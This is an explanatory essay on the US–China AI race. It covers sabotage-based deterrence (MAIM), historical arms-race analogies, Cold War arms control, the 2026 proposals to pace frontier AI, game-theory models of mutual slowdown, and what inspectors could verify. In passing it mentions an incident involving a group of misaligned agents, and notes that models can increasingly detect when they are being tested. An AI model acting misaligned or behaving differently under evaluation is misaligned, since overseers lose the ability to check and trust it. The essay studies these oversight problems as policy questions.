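There are also good reasons to doubt that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive or lasting advantage. The superintelligence would have to neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt. The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American breakthrough and adds that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the nuclear bomb either.

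From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, the most powerful ever built, yet it neither gained lasting dominance nor stopped the Soviet program. This is the closest thing to a historical test of what a monopoly on superintelligence might achieve, but it is imperfect. The United States still had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, while a country with a superintelligence might be able to extend its advantage much faster.

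### Would deterrence steady an AI race?

A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenseless would have a strong reason to attack the project first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such an attack. China would have to be unaware of what was at stake, unable to find out how close the United States was, or confident of winning. China could be confident of winning only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

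*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to create stability. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each state watches its rivals' AI projects. If one of them seems about to make a bid for superintelligence, the others respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, if those fail, physical attacks on data centers. No state makes such a bid because each expects its rivals to respond this way.

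Nuclear deterrence applied only to firing missiles, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would apply to building AI. MAIM would work only if states could see one another's projects, could wreck them, and knew what would provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy to see. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers so large and hot that developers can't easily hide them underground. Most companies' security is also too weak to keep out a major state's spies. Wildeford and Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers could conceal their data centers or spread the work over many sites. Even if a state finds the project, it may not be able to tell how dangerous the AI is.

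Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible. A company can rebuild a data center or move its work elsewhere. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might decide that sabotage is riskier than letting the United States get ahead.

The penalty may also be too small to deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state whose project is sabotaged loses only the project, which it would also have lost by giving it up voluntarily. Nuclear retaliation threatened far more than the loss of some missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, and that this would expose its intentions. If they are right, the threat would slow a project down, which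 is less than deterring it.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own would provoke an attack. But AI can take over research gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a leading state to advance in steps too small to justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, points out that the whole idea assumes there is a level of capability that rivals can detect and stop in time. He thinks fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

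They add that a vague threat can still deter. No state has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States hasn't specified exactly how it would respond. However, an attack on a power grid is plainly hostile, whereas AI companies train better models as part of their ordinary business.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They say it is closer to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The Iran comparison is fairer but less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them.

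The most serious problem is timing. A Cold War leader with missiles on submarines could wait to see whether a warning was false, because the submarines would survive an attack. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's system is finished, so a government that isn't sure what its rival is doing has a reason to strike early. Better protection for data centers wouldn't help, because according to *Against racing to AGI*, if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to use missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Weak protection is also a problem, because a foreign state that can sabotage a data center can also steal from it.

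Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They want states to discuss what would provoke sabotage and to allow inspections, and they think fear of sabotage would lead states to negotiate. This is plausible, but most of the stability would then come from the agreements. Until states reached them, the threat of sabotage could make a crisis worse.

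In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to happen. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If that happens, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is high for an estimate from a critic of MAIM. The figures are one analyst's judgment, and they treat the United States as a single decision-maker even though private companies now make many of the key decisions.

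Other researchers propose measures that would reduce the pressure to act first, as putting missiles on submarines did in the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making American AI more resilient so that the country has less to fear from a rival's success. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threatening preventive war. But resilience would not be enough if a superintelligence could defeat any defense.

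### The wartime bomb project

People who want a "Manhattan Project" for AI are comparing it to the race of 1939 to 1945, which was quite different from the Cold War. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute argues that it mattered who built the bomb first in that race, because the war would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, mattered much during the Cold War. Someone who thinks the United States and China are in a struggle for survival will therefore find the wartime comparison more natural.

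The wartime project also suggests that a race can continue after one side has dropped out. In 1942, Germany gave up on building a bomb before the war ended, and the Allies found strong evidence of this in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos because the reason for the project was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan. In the Cold War, better information at least corrected the forecasts. The wartime case implies that a crash program for superintelligence might not stop even if it turned out that China had never been racing.

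The scientists also considered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, as Katzke and Futerman recount. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The physicists could calculate that such a fire was practically impossible, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation for loss of control. The 10% in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

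### Dreadnoughts

In 1906 the British navy introduced HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all existing battleships obsolete. Britain had more of those than any other country, so it lost much of its lead, and Germany could compete in the new type of ship almost from the start. Britain went ahead partly because it expected others to build such ships anyway, and the United States was already designing two.

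Nuclear missiles accumulated, so a country that was far ahead usually stayed ahead for years. But the dreadnought race suggests that a leader's own breakthrough can help its rivals catch up. AI fits this pattern rather well, as DeepSeek showed when it quickly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. This weakens the case for rushing to extend a lead, because rushing may give a follower its next chance to catch up.

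The naval race between Britain and Germany had its own version of the missile gap. In 1909, British politicians feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it admitted, and Britain ordered eight large warships that year instead of four, but the secret German ships didn't exist. From 1912 Germany spent more on its army, and the naval race eased without a treaty, although the countries still went to war in 1914. An AI race could also ease without a treaty if one side ran short of money or found a better use for it.

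Speed also made the ships less safe. Three British battlecruisers, fast warships related to the dreadnought, blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, killing more than 3,000 men. Historians partly blame crews who had left protective doors open and piled up explosive charges to fire faster. The equivalent shortcuts in the Cold War were almost never tested in battle.

### Electricity

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which change an economy slowly as thousands of firms learn to use them. Ding argues that such technologies have brought the most power to the countries that spread them most widely, which weren't always the ones that invented them. In 1900, nearly two decades after Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920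 they supplied more than half. Katzke and Futerman cite Ding's work with Allan Dafoe to explain why, if AI develops gradually, a country won't need the best models to remain competitive.

On this view, a lead of a few months in the best models is worth little, and skipping tests to get it makes no sense. China's emphasis on putting AI into factories would be a sensible way to compete, not a sign that it had missed the race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that success depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. A careless country could therefore lose by having more accidents.

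The electricity comparison also suggests a different route to safety, through insurers. Fires and electrocutions were common enough for insurers to measure, and insurers paid for laboratories to test equipment and helped write the American electrical code of 1897. Ordinary failures of AI products could lead to similar standards. But insurers learn from many small accidents, and they could not learn from a loss of control over AI if the first one were irreversible.

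Unlike electricity, AI could do most of the work of improving itself and installing itself in factories. If it does, adoption could take a few years instead of the decades that electrification took, and a small lead would matter much more than Ding's account suggests.

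## What restrained the Cold War arms race, and can AI be restrained the same way?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first arms control agreements in 1963, less than a year after they nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba. Neither trusted the other, so they mostly agreed to limits that each could check for itself. The agreements made the rivalry less dangerous without ending it, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

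Efforts to restrain AI are roughly where nuclear arms control was in 1963. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, and the heads of several AI companies say they want to slow down, but no agreement limits how fast anyone can develop AI.

### What the Cold War agreements did

| Agreement | What it did | How each side checked | What it left free |
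|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | Linked Washington and Moscow by teletype | Nothing to check | All weapons |
| **Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963** | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Air samples, seismometers and satellites | Underground tests |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972** | Allowed each side two missile defense sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | Satellites | Offensive missiles |
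| **Interim Agreement, 1972** | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years | Satellites | Bombers, accuracy and the number of warheads on each missile |
| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Banned developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No inspections | Research for defense |
| **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987** | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and the nuclear material from the scrapped ones |

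During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The hotline cut such delays to minutes. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Lyndon Johnson used it to explain to Moscow why American aircraft had taken off in the eastern Mediterranean.

The two sides had hoped to ban all nuclear tests, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake from a distance. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They settled for banning the tests they could detect from outside. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

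The ABM Treaty dealt with a cause of the arms race. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would have to build more missiles to be sure of retaliating. The Interim Agreement was less successful because it counted launchers while both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile. An American submarine with 16 launch tubes could carry about 160 warheads and still count as 16 launchers. Both sides added thousands of warheads over the following decade.

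Satellites could catch some cheating. In 1983 they spotted a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

The INF Treaty went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories for up to 13 years. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so American inspectors measured what left through the gate. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

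The worst cheating was on the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could check. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its program, hiding much of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin didn't acknowledge the truth until 1992. Satellites had photographed the buildings, but a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks like one that grows them for a weapon. Western governments learned how large the program was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989.

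Treaties weren't the only restraint. Missiles on submarines made a surprise attack pointless, and by the 1980s the Soviet economy could barely support its army. The skeptical view that the two sides gave up only what they no longer wanted is partly right, since missile defenses in 1972 were expensive and didn't work well. But a government that wants to stop building something still needs to know that its rival has stopped too, and the 1972 and 1987 treaties provided that assurance.

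This kind of restraint has since weakened. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. China has little interest in joining a replacement, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A freeze on AI would pose a similar problem for China, which would have to accept second place.

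### From a staff petition to a White House accord

The recent proposals to restrain AI began inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories later rose to 1,386. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" today, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

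On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow down now. Pacing, as he uses the word, means deliberately limiting the rate of progress without halting it. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically since about the summer, and the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he believes, even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

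- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
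- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay the same day, and that Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported it too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei was making a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. That suspicion is more reasonable for a ban on releasing model weights, which would protect the leading companies, than for a limit on how fast the best models improve, which would give everyone else time to catch up.

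Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and ended their summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But on 25 September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

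The incident channel, often called a hotline, more closely resembles a 1971 agreement in which the two superpowers promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. That promise was useful because each side knew what kind of event it covered. The AI channel is vaguer. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and most incidents so far have happened inside private companies.

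Four days after the summit, on 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can tell whether a company follows its own rules, but the Accord doesn't set a limit on how fast companies develop AI that auditors could enforce.

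In his second essay, in November, Amodei asked for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing. He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

### What would a speed limit measure?

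Limiting AI progress requires a way to measure it. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass one without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

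Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If the words that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model might score 8. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, applies to any language model and tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, so a company could tell in advance when its models would reach a limit.

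Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

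The Interim Agreement of 1972 had the same problem. It limited missile launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union competed to put more warheads on each one. A limit on perplexity would similarly lead companies to compete through reinforcement learning. A limit based on several measures would be harder to get around, particularly if they included tests of the abilities that people worry about most. But some of those tests would have to stay secret, because companies could otherwise train their models to fail them.

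### Has anyone slowed down?

There is little sign that AI companies are slowing down. In August, before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but by December a version of Astra was among the strongest models on the market. At the end of November, the News International reported that Google DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited faster Gemini releases partly to AI that helps build its successors.

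Three months is a short time to judge by. Models released in the autumn may have been in training before September, and if a company is spending longer on safety before its next release, that won't be visible yet. Still, each company has reason to wait for the others to slow down first, and none of the announcements since September binds a company to a slower schedule.

Diplomacy has moved a little faster. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would set up the direct channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

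Trump and Xi then discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Reports of the summit don't make clear whether officials held the separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue that the White House had promised.

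Bessent named one more specific result: no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This broadens a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments have good reasons of their own to keep the promise. This matters because neither could check whether the other was keeping it. An outside observer can't tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation carefully or approved it in two seconds.

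### How long could one country slow down?

Amodei wants to slow AI without giving up the American lead over China, so American companies acting alone can gain no more time than the length of their lead, however sharply they slow down. If they are three months ahead and cut their speed in half while Chinese companies continue at the old speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after six. By then American companies have made three months' worth of progress in six months, so they have gained three months for safety research. If they stopped completely until Chinese companies caught up, they would also gain three months.

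Recent estimates put the American lead in models at between two and "several" months. The delay of one to two years that Amodei hopes for would therefore require either a much longer lead or an agreement with China. Anthropic's plan to tighten chip controls aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be about long enough for that delay.

The arithmetic is too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend on copying American ones. If half of their speed came from following American advances, halving the American pace would cut theirs by a quarter. The same three-month lead would then last a year and allow a six-month delay. Nobody has measured that share, but it would have to be very large for the present lead to allow a two-year delay.

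The two ways of getting more time, cooperating with China and restricting its access to chips, also interfere with each other. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation while "holding the line on export controls". The US government did both in November, restricting China's access to advanced chips again three days before the Shenzhen summit. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans want both safety talks and a permanent lead. Bessent more or less confirmed this when he said that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Even so, China's foreign ministry had said in September that it was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue, though it wants the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*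 (2026).

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, responded to the call for pacing by urging the United States to seek an international deal. Both sides would slow down together under a deal, so the size of the leader's advantage would no longer limit how much it could slow down. Fudenberg and Koh describe the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* as relying partly on the threat of sabotage to maintain such a deal.

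David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says companies that want to slow down can do so without new rules. A single company can, as OpenAI did with Astra, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, even for a good purpose. This is one reason Amodei's second step needs government help. Sacks's approach also leaves each company under the competitive pressure that the employees described in July.

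### When would companies keep to a slower pace?

Two companies might still restrain each other without a law if both are afraid enough of the same disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how afraid they have to be. In their model, safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, and AI development advances at a speed of at most 1. There is no danger while the leading company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster may end both companies' profits at any time, and the risk may rise as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

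A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each one's progress speeds up by 1 − *g* and its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A leader that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival does not slow down too. The outcome depends on whether the danger of racing is below, between or above these two numbers.

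In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed. The two thresholds for the danger are then 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, the companies do better by racing even when both do it, and no agreement to pace will last. If the danger is above 1, constant racing can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't. Between the two thresholds, the companies are in a stag hunt, and each will race if it expects the other to.

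Most of the argument about AI is probably about this middle range, where the temptation to race can be small. With the danger at 0.9, consider a leader that slows down until a rival who never slows catches up, and then races. It ends up with only 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, but that loss is enough to make it race from the start. Trust or a treaty has to make up the difference for the leader to slow down.

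Faster safety research makes pacing easier in this model. When the safe pace is nine-tenths of top speed, the two numbers fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies can go almost as fast safely as they could by racing. In Gan's model, better safety research tempted labs to go faster and so lost much of its benefit. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a pace at which there is no danger, and better research raises that pace. If an AI model is already too capable for safety research to handle, a pause leaves it dangerous until the research catches up.

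Inspections also matter in this model because they shorten the time a company can cheat unnoticed. If a company can hide its newest AI models for *L* months and breaks an agreement on the first day, it can build a lead worth (1 − *g*)*L* months of full-speed work before anyone notices. With safety research at half speed and a delay of six months, the cheater gains three months, and its rival can punish it only by racing from behind. In the middle range, pacing survives if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay by reporting what companies have built before they release it.

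In the model, both companies know exactly how dangerous racing is and how far safety research has progressed, but real companies disagree about both. A company that puts the danger at 0.4 will see no reason for an agreement that seems obvious to a company that puts it at 0.9, and may think the other is only pretending to be worried. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, which have the same disagreement, and neither lets the other's evaluators into its labs.

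### What could inspectors check?

The National Institute for Public Policy argues that counting and capping works for weapons but not for AI. How well this argument holds depends on what inspectors examine.

| What they inspect | What they could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips and power supplies** | Roughly how much computing a site can do | What the chips are being used for, and computing rented elsewhere |
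| **Finished models** | What a model does in their tests | Abilities that the tests don't bring out, and models that nobody shows them |
| **Records of training** | Whether a company trained a model in the way it declared | Training that it didn't declare |
| **Daily work inside a company** | Safety practices, incidents and unreleased models | A secret project at another site |

Computing power is the easiest to count, because advanced chips come from very few factories. But the number of chips is a weak guide to what a developer can achieve. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and 10,000 would need about ten months.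 Ten thousand chips use around 15 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers.

A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to be low enough to catch many projects, and developers would keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Counting the chips inside a country would also miss computing rented from data centers abroad, which Chinese companies have used and which the American restrictions of November were partly meant to curb. The institute's objection is strongest here. But counting launchers gave each side some idea of what the other could do, even though launchers were also a poor measure of nuclear strength.

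A finished model is harder to control than a missile. The INF Treaty's inspectors could watch a crew cut a missile in half, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, so nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. Tests of a model's abilities would be of limited use, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Checking the training itself may be more promising. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights they are working on. A company would later hand over its training records, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. To hide a large run, a company would have to forge the records, which would be very hard, or use chips the inspectors didn't know about. The method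 would need secure hardware in most of the world's advanced chips, including those China is learning to make for itself.

Embedded evaluators would see the most, and they need no new technology. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. The nearest precedent between rival countries is the inspectors at Votkinsk, but their job was easier because they could measure a missile at the factory gate without learning how to build it. Someone with an employee's access to an AI company would see its most valuable secrets. American companies can accept this from an American nonprofit, but it is hard to imagine either government accepting it from the other. An agreement between them would probably have to start with chips and training records, which would reveal less.
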